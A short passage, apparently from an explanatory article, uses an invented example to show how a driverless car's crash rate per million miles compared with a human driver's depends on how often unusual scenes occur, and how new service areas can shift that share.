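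The total also depends on how common unusual scenes are. In the invented example, the driverless car loses its advantage once unusual scenes make up about 0.8 per cent of the miles. At 1 per cent, the car has 4.99 crashes per million miles and the human driver has 4.36. An earthquake could change the proportion for a few days, and a company can change it permanently by opening a service on freeways or in a city with more roadworks. Its cars may therefore not have as low a crash rate there as on familiar streets.
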